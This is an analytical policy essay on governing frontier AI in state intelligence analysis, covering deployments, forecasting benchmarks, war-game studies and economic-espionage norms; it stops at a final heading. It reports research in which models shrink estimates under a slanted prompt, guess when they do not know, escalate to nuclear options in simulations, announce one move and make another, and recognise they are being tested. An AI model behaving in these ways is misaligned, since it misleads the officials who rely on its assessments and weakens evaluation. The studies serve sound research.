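# Governing frontier AI in strategic intelligence analysis while protecting civilian research

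## What strategic intelligence analysis is and what frontier AI does in it

Strategic intelligence analysis turns collected information into judgements about another state's capabilities and intentions, for national leaders who must decide how to respond. Martin's *ai and expertise*, an article published by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), describes intelligence as a delegation. Leaders cannot sit in on a foreign cabinet meeting or inspect a rival's missiles, so they rely on a professional service to collect the information and to interpret it, and the interpretation is the analysis. The best-known American analytic product, the President's Daily Brief, is secret, but the annual threat assessment of the Director of National Intelligence is public. A typical strategic judgement appears in the 2026 edition, which, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global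 threat in new report* (2026), identified China as the most capable competitor of the United States in AI.

### The intelligence cycle

Intelligence agencies describe their work as a cycle, which the CIA's *The intelligence cycle* divides into five steps. In planning and direction, also called tasking, a policymaker poses a question, and officers list what they know and what they still need to find out. Collection gathers raw information from foreign newspapers and broadcasts, agents' reports, intercepted communications and satellite photographs. Processing makes that material usable, for instance by translating a document or describing an image. In analysis, officers work out how the pieces fit together, why events are happening and what may come next. Dissemination delivers the written result to the policymaker, who often comes back with more questions. *How the IC Works*, published jointly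 by the 18 agencies of the U.S. Intelligence Community, adds evaluation as a sixth step that runs throughout. In practice, the steps don't always run in order, because analysts keep finding gaps and sending collectors back for more information.

Collection, cyber operations and targeting use some of the same AI models as analysis but raise different problems. Collection obtains the information, and its legal questions concern surveillance. Cyber operations break into computer networks or defend them. Targeting picks out things to strike, and it moves much faster than analysis. In AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, cited 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 air campaign against Iran. That averages about 340 a day, whereas army doctrine teaches a coordination cell to handle 13 or 14. A strategic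 assessment is a document that somebody reads before anyone acts. *Off Target* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that organisations restrict AI systems according to their use. Systems for analysis get limited data, those for planning get no authority to carry plans out, and those for cyber work run in sealed environments under human oversight.

In strategic analysis, military intelligence covers armed forces, and economic intelligence covers production, trade, finance and technology. Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* gives an example of each. A military analyst might combine optical satellite images, radar images and intercepted signals to find out whether a rival is moving troops. An economic analyst might track several indicators at once to judge whether a country is heading for the kind of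 instability that often precedes political upheaval.

### Models, weights and access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Engineers train it rather than writing rules for its behaviour. They run huge quantities of text and other data through a network and adjust the network's internal numbers, called model weights, until its outputs improve. A large model may have trillions of weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Running it to get answers is called inference, and the text a user submits is a prompt. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a speciality, such as military reporting.

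Most users never handle a model's weights. They send prompts through an interface to computers that the developer or a cloud company runs. The developer can log those prompts, refuse some of them or close the account. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer has none of these powers over a copy on somebody else's machine. In a third arrangement, a company installs a closed model on a classified government network, on machines cut off from the internet. Microsoft built an early system of this kind for US intelligence agencies. University of Maryland's *CIA Adopts Microsoft's Generative AI Model for Sensitive Data Analysis* reported that up to 10,000 people could in theory use it.

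### Known uses in the United States and Britain

Almost all public information about these deployments comes from officials' speeches, company statements or journalists' unnamed sources. Outsiders can learn that a system exists and roughly what it is for, but not how much it improves the analysis.

In a speech on 9 April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis said the tools would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards, but would not do the analysts' thinking. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Ellis expected that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step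 tasks by themselves. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described the AI-generated report as made with no human involvement, but Defense One's account of the speech does not go that far. The difference matters because a draft that an analyst checked and corrected would be a much smaller step.

Analysts already use two other systems. The trade outlet ExecutiveBiz reports that all 18 agencies use Osiris, a CIA-built platform. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, Osiris summarises large volumes of open-source material and lets analysts ask questions about it through a chatbot. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own analytic service, has put a language model named ChatDIA on the government's top-secret network. Robert Kinney, the DIA's chief AI officer, said in ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI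 Sprint, MCP Adoption* that the agency is adapting ChatDIA to support agents and will pair agents with its older data before giving them mission work.

Most of the evidence that Claude is used in intelligence analysis consists of statements by its developer, Anthropic. In June 2025, the company announced versions of Claude for national security customers (The Washington Times, 2025). It expected the government to use them for intelligence analysis and threat assessment, and said that they refused less often when handling classified material. In February 2026, its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that Claude was "extensively deployed" across national security agencies, and listed intelligence analysis first among its uses. That same week, SiliconANGLE's *Even as Anthropic moves deeper into enterprise, it hits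 a wall* (2026) reported that no other major chatbot had approval for classified work. In March, a dispute over Anthropic's usage limits led the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and the department has since signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* reports that these agreements cover networks for secret and more highly restricted data.

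The evidence on the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, comes only from press reports. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* cites an Axios story, based on two unnamed sources, that the agency was using Mythos Preview, a model then open to about 40 organisations. Anthropic had restricted access because of the model's skill at cyber attack, so the NSA's interest may have little to do with analysis. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) cites another unattributed report, that an NSA reorganisation includes a mission centre for AI, expected to be fully working in January 2027. Both reports are consistent with a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that ordered the agencies to buy and adopt AI faster.

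Less public detail is available about Britain. Axios reported that British intelligence services had access to Mythos through the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. Semafor notes that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, was already using AI in 2024. Neither report describes a particular analytic task.

This list excludes GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. It had drawn 1.7 million users by August 2026, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). The platform offers ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for unclassified work such as logistics, policy and administration, and the Pentagon develops its classified AI separately. Counting its users as intelligence users would greatly overstate the scale of AI use in intelligence analysis.

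### What is known of China

Evidence about the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, comes less from speeches than from the patents, journal articles and invitations to tender that the PLA and its suppliers publish. Haver (2025) searched these for intelligence work in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future. In June 2024, researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities described adapting Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, for military open-source intelligence. A research institute of the state arms maker Norinco patented a more ambitious design. Its engineers proposed fine-tuning ChatGLM, a Chinese open-weight model, on data from human sources, intercepts, imagery, technical intelligence and public material, so that one model could support every step of the intelligence cycle.

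Another institute of the Academy filed a patent application for a method of extracting political and economic events from the internet for use in strategic analysis. The application discussed fine-tuning a closed American model through OpenAI's interface. So the PLA's designers have looked at both models whose weights they could download and services that a foreign company could in principle have refused them.

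Since early 2025, Chinese military and security agencies have favoured DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents over six months for tools built on its models, on a portal that posts some 25,000 notices a day. According to a Reuters story carried by BusinessWorld, Reuters saw a dozen such tenders and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen model, but could not verify every tender in Cheung and Lau's research. The firmest public accusation comes from a US State Department spokesperson, quoted in the Taipei Times (2025), who said that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. Because this claim comes from a rival government, it deserves the same caution as a Chinese statement about the CIA.

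Tenders and patents can show that someone wants or has designed a tool, but they don't prove that anyone uses it. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 in *China's Military AI Wish List*. Some sought systems to predict social unrest and political tension abroad from news, social media and business data. Most were small, with deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experimentation more than established practice. The closest thing to proof of use in analysis is a claim by the contractor TRS. Haver reports that TRS lists "multiple defense departments" and two PLA universities as customers for its open-source intelligence model, which it built on DeepSeek. Haver warns that sellers have reason to exaggerate, and judges only that the PLA is "likely" using DeepSeek for intelligence.

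### One question, followed through the cycle

Suppose a minister asks whether a rival navy is preparing to blockade a neighbouring island within three months. Each use of the model in this invented case matches one that officials have described or patent applicants have proposed.

At the tasking stage, the analyst needs indicators, which are observable signs that would appear if the answer were yes. The analyst asks the model for everything a state must do before a blockade and gets a long list: coast guard and naval ships leaving port together, fuel moving to coastal depots, new rules for inspecting merchant ships, and unusual purchases of grain and oil. The analyst then strikes out the signs that also accompany the navy's yearly exercise.

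Agents, satellites and intercept stations then collect the information. The model sorts what arrives and compares it with the list. It might flag that nobody has photographed the northern fuel depot for nine days, and the analyst can ask for a radar image, since radar works through cloud.

The labour AI saves is easiest to see in processing. Thousands of port notices, local news stories and intercepted calls come in, most of them irrelevant and none in the analyst's language. The model translates them, extracts dates, places and ship names, and arranges the results in a timeline. According to The Cipher Brief, the NSA already automates translation and speaker identification in more than 90 languages so that analysts can concentrate on the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts.

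The analyst has at least three explanations to test: an exercise, a threat that the rival wants others to notice, and a real blockade. The analyst has the model argue for each and list the evidence against it. Haver found that Chinese military researchers have recommended much the same to guard against analysts' own biases. The grain purchases might fit all three explanations, while the inspection rules fit only the last two. The model can lay that out and draft a key judgement, but it can't independently verify whether an admiral on an intercepted call expected to be overheard. The analyst has to weigh that possibility and choose between "unlikely" and "likely". A mistake by either the analyst or the model could contribute to a crisis.

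For dissemination, the model cuts the assessment to one page for the minister and prepares a longer version for the defence staff. It can also use the file to answer follow-up questions. The Cipher Brief's article describes a hypothetical ambassador questioning such a system in the half-hour before meeting a foreign counterpart, and says that elements of this exist today.

### Why the use is hard to isolate

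Almost nothing in that sequence is specific to spying. A historian of the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 could submit the same request for indicators. An economist estimating what a closed strait would cost world trade would want the same port notices, translated and in the same order. The Norinco patent includes prompt templates, and a bank's research department could use the one for analysis unchanged. It instructs the model to act as a strategic analyst, look for hidden patterns and threats in light of politics, economics and history, and return a report with scenarios.

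In the study of PLA tenders, for example, Probasco and colleagues at a university research centre used a language model to pick out military documents, translate them from Chinese and extract the details of each project. They then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the originals. An intelligence officer with the same documents would have done the same, probably with a similar model.

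An intelligence officer's use of a model differs from a scholar's in who is asking, what secret material goes in with the prompt, and who receives the answer. None of these is a property of the model. A developer that serves the model over an interface can sometimes infer who is asking from an account and its pattern of use. When the model runs on an isolated government network or from downloaded weights, the developer may not be able to see any of the three.

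## Deciding whether this use needs rules at all

A government that wants special rules for AI in strategic analysis has to justify them, because its agencies already work under surveillance law, secrecy rules and their own standards of analysis. The usual justification is that models change what analysts conclude, that errors in those conclusions or the speed of their delivery can push leaders towards escalating a dispute, and that rules would reduce this danger by more than they would weaken security. All three premises must hold, and the evidence for them is uneven.

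### Whether models change what analysts conclude

A direct test of whether a model changes analysts' assessments would give two groups the same secret file, one group with a model and one without, and compare their assessments. As far as outsiders know, agencies have published no such comparison, but the indirect case is still strong. A model that sorts ten thousand intercepts largely determines which fifty the analyst reads. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 American practitioners, who expected AI to improve every phase of the intelligence cycle, mainly because analysts cannot read everything agencies collect. Respondents also warned of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it.

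It is harder to say whether the changes are improvements, and forecasting tournaments offer the best public measure. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, and hides the humans' answers from the AI systems. The AI team's score is zero if the teams did equally well and negative if the humans did better. The AI team scored -20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, it scored -1.25 on 99 shared questions, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap shrank to 0.26 points that summer, again statistically insignificant, though humans still took the top four individual places. In September, AI systems came first, second and fifth in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, according to the Hindustan Times article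 *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

A second benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a long record of unusually accurate forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts all date from 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound, and the institute lists the same caveat. The Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem because the human and AI teams forecast the same events in the same months.

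It is less clear how far these results carry over to intelligence. A typical tournament question asks how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, where the answer soon becomes public and nobody is trying to mislead the forecaster. A rival navy keeps its plans secret and tries to mislead anyone forecasting them. Ministers also ask conditional questions, such as whether sending ships would make a blockade less likely. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the institute tested such questions about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at them, and that specialists still rank the systems below the best humans on these questions. The top forecasting systems are also specialist products, which often combine several models with a search for current news. General models lag them by about six months, and on an isolated network the agency would have to supply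 the news itself.

An average score also doesn't show how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, measures this as the share of factual questions a model guessed on instead of declining, out of those it failed to answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put that rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates exclude the questions a model answered correctly. A model that knew 80% of the answers and guessed on 59% of the rest would be wrong on about 12% of all questions, compared with less than 1% if it guessed on 4% of the rest. An analyst who cannot tell a guess from a known fact has to check both, so for this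 work a model that declines more often may be more useful than one that knows slightly more.

Pressure from the person asking is another source of error. This is an old problem in intelligence, where a minister may want a particular answer. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 models simulated records of hospital prices before and after a merger. In the simulation, the merger raised prices in three departments and had no effect in three others. One prompt asked the model to determine the effect, while another said that the user wanted to show that prices had not risen. The most accurate models under the neutral prompt, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were often the ones that shrank their estimates most under the slanted prompt.

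Even if a helpful assistant should treat "I want to show" as an instruction, Allen and Peterson argue that it could adjust its presentation without changing its estimate. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, and analyzing hospital prices is very different from analyzing naval movements. But an agency could repeat the test on its own system in an afternoon, using a question whose answer it already knows.

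### War games with models as leaders

Early research on escalation had language models run simulated governments. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five models. In each game, one model ran all eight nations, which chose daily from 27 actions over 14 days. As Elbaum and Panter (2025) recount in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, every model escalated at first, none reduced tensions over the course of a game, and the escalation followed no predictable pattern. In rare cases it reached nuclear use. GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only model not trained on human feedback. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with national security experts in the same simulated US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive. All these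 models are now several generations old.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

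In 95% of the games, at least one side reached or passed the rung for tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. That figure somewhat overstates actual use because it includes threats of strategic attack, which rank above tactical use on the ladder. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower rung, and a rule that simulates accidents raised its choice to the top.

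GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and rarely reached the tactical rung. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight and reached that rung every time. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

The rules of the game also favour escalation. Each turn, the side that acts more forcefully gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins outright, so any model trying to win has a reason to escalate. The rules do not fully explain the results, since GPT-5.2 showed restraint in the open-ended games under the same rules, but they make the 95% figure a poor guide to what any of these models would recommend to a government.

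Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave models a role closer to an adviser's. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a named state in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of escalation responses, and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. These rates are far below those in Payne's games, which suggests that the set-up strongly affects the results.

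The more useful finding for intelligence agencies is that the models' answers were unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model but also the most likely to recommend nuclear use, at 1.9%. Answers also varied with the state receiving the advice. Nuclear options made up 31% of the answers for North Korea and 10% of those for the United States. That difference could reflect a stereotype or a fair reading of the two states' doctrines. The benchmark cannot show which, because it has no correct answers and no human comparison.

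Smaller changes to the prompt also matter. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that all eight of the newer models it tested escalated more after a prompt that primed them with coercion, although its measure of escalation includes economic pressure and harsh rhetoric. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) kept the history of a fictional crisis fixed and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

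### From simulated leaders to analysts' aids

In a war game, the model decides what a state does. When a model assists an intelligence analyst, it helps estimate what another state is doing, and that estimate passes through the analyst, an editor and a leader before anyone acts on it. None of these experiments tested whether a mistaken assessment would change a leader's decision, or whether someone would catch the mistake first. A more relevant experiment would give officials the same crisis file with and without a model's assessment and compare their decisions.

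The test situation affects behaviour too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* reports that several models refused a direct question about launching a nuclear strike but took part when researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. CNAS reports that in some safety tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be under test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. A model that treats a crisis as a game could be more reckless or more careful than it would be in an agency's software. A real crisis would also be unfamiliar, and CNAS argues that flaws missed in testing are most likely to surface amid the friction, deception and rapid change of a conflict.

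One part of Payne's experiment resembles intelligence work, because each model had to forecast its opponent's moves. The forecasts were fairly accurate in open-ended games but sometimes failed badly near a deadline. In one game, Gemini forecast an all-out conventional effort, citing GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. In another, GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had announced to poor self-calibration, when the pattern looked more like a strategy. Human analysts call this second mistake mirror-imaging, or assuming that the other side thinks as you do. Errors like these would leave a leader surprised by an attack, and a safeguard against aggressive advice would not prevent them.

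### Speed, and the strike on Minab

In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 54% of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% expected it to reduce it. The question covered AI in general, including weapons. Respondents' top concern about military AI was that operations would move faster than humans could command them.

The closest real case to that concern comes from targeting. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials, including Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

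The companies' statements do not establish the cause. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike.

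The officials' account and the companies' statements could all be true. An out-of-date file can mislead a person as easily as it can a model, and someone who approves hundreds of targets may approve a bad one. If the officials are right, the case is evidence that human review can fail when it is rushed. It is not evidence that a model misread another state's intentions, and strategic assessments are seldom so rushed. The case does show the value of records, because months after the strike the head of the company that built the model could not say whether anyone had used it. A log of which system produced which recommendation might not have saved anyone in Minab, but it would have settled part of the dispute.

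### The case against rules

Elbaum and Panter argue that restrictions are premature because simpler remedies exist. They partly repeated the 2024 war game with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, to almost zero cut the average escalation score by 48%. Adding a short instruction to consider de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions.

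This is good evidence, from one model, that how an agency sets up a system matters. It is less helpful for analysis, where the aim is accuracy, because a model told to favour de-escalation might also play down a real threat. The experiment also did not measure whether the simulated nations achieved their other objectives. The finding is a better argument against bans than against rules, since a government could require its agencies to use settings that work.

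A more basic objection is that intelligence makes war less likely. Leaders who know little about a rival may assume the worst and arm accordingly. Early US estimates projected that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missile launchers within a few years. In September 1961, National Intelligence Estimate 11-8/1-61, which drew on early satellite photographs, put the current number at 10 to 25. If AI helps analysts understand more of what their agencies already collect, a rule that slows them down could cause a miscalculation. The forecasting results give this objection some support, at least for questions whose answers soon become public.

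International law offers little basis for a ban. No treaty generally prohibits one state from spying on another in peacetime. The Hague Regulations of 1907 permit gathering information about an enemy in war, although a state may put a spy it catches on trial. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by legal experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, though the method may be. Breaking into a computer or planting an agent usually violates the target state's own law. Analysis is even less likely to be prohibited, since much of it consists of reading documents that someone else has obtained or that anyone can buy. The lack of an existing ban still leaves states free to regulate their own agencies or agree limits with others.

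Arms control treaties have even protected some intelligence gathering. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that states routinely use reconnaissance satellites to check compliance. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites while they were checking compliance, and not to deliberately hide things from them. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads until it expired in February 2026, contained a similar promise. Each promise covered only the checking of its own treaty, not intelligence gathering in general.

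A rival may also ignore any rule, and Chinese military researchers have already adapted open-weight models that no foreign government can recall. How much this matters depends on the rule. Requiring an agency to put an important question to a model five times and compare the answers improves its assessments whatever Beijing does. But a government that forbids its analysts a capability the rival keeps puts itself at a disadvantage and may gain nothing in return.

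### Hidden nuclear forces

The claim that better knowledge reduces the risk of war has an important exception. Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, which Fujimoto and Benz describe as the assurance that a state can retaliate after an enemy attacks first. Submarines and mobile missile launchers provide that assurance largely because the enemy does not know where they are. If a model combined satellite images, intercepted signals, maintenance contracts and road closures to narrow a launcher's likely position from a province to a valley, the analyst's country would gain knowledge that made the launcher's owner less secure.

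A state that fears losing its deterrent might scatter its forces, keep them on higher alert, give junior commanders the authority to launch, or fire early in a crisis. Each of these steps makes an accidental or hasty war more likely. The state might take them even if the model does not work, as long as it believes the model might.

Frontier AI could destabilise relations between nuclear rivals if it located hidden nuclear forces, but there is no public evidence that it has done so. States were also hunting each other's submarines for decades before language models existed. Finding one launcher is much easier than finding all of them at the same moment and destroying them before any can fire, and the owner can add decoys, move launchers more often or build more missiles. Still, the possibility is enough to refute the general claim that intelligence is stabilising. Learning that a rival does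 not intend to attack reassures both sides, but learning where its retaliatory forces are hidden may reassure only one. A rule could in principle treat these two subjects differently, but the same satellite photographs can be used to count launchers for a treaty and to help locate them for a strike.

### The options

A government can rely on existing law and ordinary supervision instead of adding special rules. This is reasonable if models mostly help and experienced analysts catch most of their mistakes. The Pentagon took a similar view of military AI in its January 2026 strategy. According to CNAS, it judged moving too slowly a greater risk than imperfect alignment, in which a system does not fully pursue the aims its operators intend. The main weakness of relying on existing rules is that errors are discovered late, often after a leader has acted on them. Early signs of failure would be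 judgements that nobody can trace to a source, and analysts who regularly approve a model's drafts unchanged.

Rules on conduct govern how a state's own analysts use a model. They might require repeated runs, neutral wording, a record of what the model contributed and a named person who answers for the result. The evidence fits this option best, because researchers have measured unstable answers, guessing and slanted estimates, and fairly simple procedures address each of them. The rules also work without a rival's cooperation. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, practitioners rated testing and evaluation the most effective protection against catastrophic AI risks and international coordination the least effective. The procedures take time, which is scarcest in a crisis, when the rules matter most. If the records become less complete as events speed up, the rules are failing.

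Access rules determine who may use a model at all. In June 2026, the US government used an export control to force Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its two most powerful models, and OpenAI agreed to let the government vet the first customers for GPT-5.6. The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* reports that CIA director John Ratcliffe defended this approach by likening such models to "digital nuclear weapons". The danger of miscalculation is a poor reason for such rules. If better analysis makes leaders less likely to misjudge each other, that applies in Beijing as much as in Washington, and denying a rival the model could leave it worse informed. Keeping an advantage and preventing cyber attacks are stronger reasons. A government should say which reason it is relying on, because the rules will also harm foreign universities and companies.

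Limits on capability restrict what a model can do for every user, so a general limit would also affect the historians and banks that need the same abilities. A narrower limit might bar states from building systems to track each other's retaliatory forces. That would address the most serious danger with little effect on civilian research, but a state that adopted it alone would give up a military advantage without making its own forces harder to find.

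## Drawing the line for economic intelligence

Governments use economic intelligence to find out whether sanctions are hurting a rival, which imports it could not replace, what its trade negotiators might concede and how fast its factories could make missiles. Commercial espionage is secretly taking a company's information to help a competitor, and states do this when their agencies steal for domestic firms. Some writers call commercial espionage "economic espionage", which makes it easy to confuse with economic intelligence.

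A foreign turbine maker's order book could help a minister judge a rival country's energy plans, or help a domestic turbine maker decide which customers to approach. The information may be the same, but the purpose and the recipient differ. Purpose is hard to prove. A benefit to domestic firms does not prove a commercial purpose, because sanctions and tariffs often help some company at home.

### The American rule

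The White House's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014), known as PPD-28, let agencies collect "foreign private commercial information or trade secrets" only to protect the national security of the United States or its partners and allies. They could not collect it to give American companies or business sectors a competitive advantage. Under a footnote, certain economic purposes did not count as competitive advantage, such as identifying sanctions violations or finding out whether a government was directing a company.

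President Biden revoked that part of PPD-28 in October 2022. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* (2022) left only two sections and a classified annex in force. The White House's *Executive Order 14086* (2022), issued the same day, repeats the ban in almost the same words but omits the footnote and does not define competitive advantage. The revoked footnote is therefore still the clearest official guide to what the ban allows.

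The order lets agencies use signals intelligence, which is mainly intercepted communications, to assess a foreign government and the entities it controls, if the aim is to protect national security. It uses an earlier order's definition of national security, which includes foreign relations, so trade talks can qualify. Agencies may use data collected in bulk, without search terms, for only six purposes. These include countering terrorism and cyber threats, but not preparing for tariff talks.

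The order does not cover agents' reports or an analyst's study of purchased shipping records. It also offers little to a foreign company that suspects a breach. Its complaints procedure is open only to individuals, who must complain about their own personal information and cannot do so on behalf of an organisation.

The order appears to remain in force, though the evidence is indirect. Tech Policy Press (2026) describes it as part of the current EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which lets companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reported on 19 November that the framework was still operating while an appeal was pending at the EU's highest court. *The EU–US Data Privacy Framework* (Given and Hong, 2026) describes a campaign against the framework that focuses on whether American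 oversight bodies are independent. If the president had revoked the order, the campaigners would have had a much simpler argument.

### The 2015 understanding and the G20 statement

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, with "the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial ...". The agreement therefore does not cover hacking an arms maker to learn about its missiles. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) and the US Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit* give the same core wording for the agreement.

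Two other items in the Chinese list go further. One rejects misappropriating business secrets to help a state's own companies, whether or not a computer is used. The other concerns national security reviews of foreign investments, in which outsiders may give the government information about a deal. Both countries promised not to use that information to promote a competitor's interests for reasons unrelated to security. The government obtains the information lawfully, so the promise restricts only what officials do with it. This promise is the closest model for a rule on AI among the 2015 commitments.

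In November 2015, the leaders of the G20 (2015) affirmed that no country should "conduct or support ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the same commercial intent. ICT means information and communications technology. Obama said the United States had drafted the G20's cyber norms, according to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*. The G20 text omits "knowingly", so it is slightly broader than the bilateral promise, but it provides no way to check compliance. Both are political commitments with no end date, so their force in 2026 depends on whether governments keep them.

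### Whether China kept to the understanding

The best early evidence comes from FireEye, an American security company that investigated break-ins and monitored clients' networks. According to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* (2016), FireEye found 262 successful intrusions by 72 suspected China-based groups between early 2013 and June 2016, 182 of them against American companies. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the count fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016, but cautions that the hackers may have become harder to detect.

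The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding, so something else must have started it. MIT Technology Review reports that John Carlin, a senior American prosecutor, credited a campaign of indictments, sanctions and diplomacy. It also describes a theory that purely commercial theft was never a priority for China's central government. The Cipher Brief emphasises Xi's efforts to control China's hackers, some of whom were also attacking Chinese companies. The understanding may still have accelerated the decline.

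By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the 2015 agreement. The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* quotes the US Trade Representative's finding in March that Chinese cyber espionage against American companies "persists and continues to evolve". It also summarises an Australian Strategic Policy Institute review that found China clearly or probably in breach of its agreements with the United States, Germany and Australia. In November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the 2015 agreement, although he also said that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since then, according to a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post. A later briefing note for G20 leaders, *State-sponsored economic cyberespionage and the risk to nations’ prosperity*, called the threat "more significant than ever".

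FireEye counted break-ins, but the promise was about their purpose. A stolen aircraft design could go to China's air force, which the understanding allows, to a Chinese manufacturer, which it forbids, or to both. Even an indictment may not establish the purpose. In one case involving the positioning company Trimble, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes, the alleged motive was "commercial advantage and private financial gain", which leaves open whether the hackers were working for the state. The public evidence supports a large fall in hacking followed by renewed violations, but it cannot show how much of the hacking was commercial at any point.

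### Inference without theft

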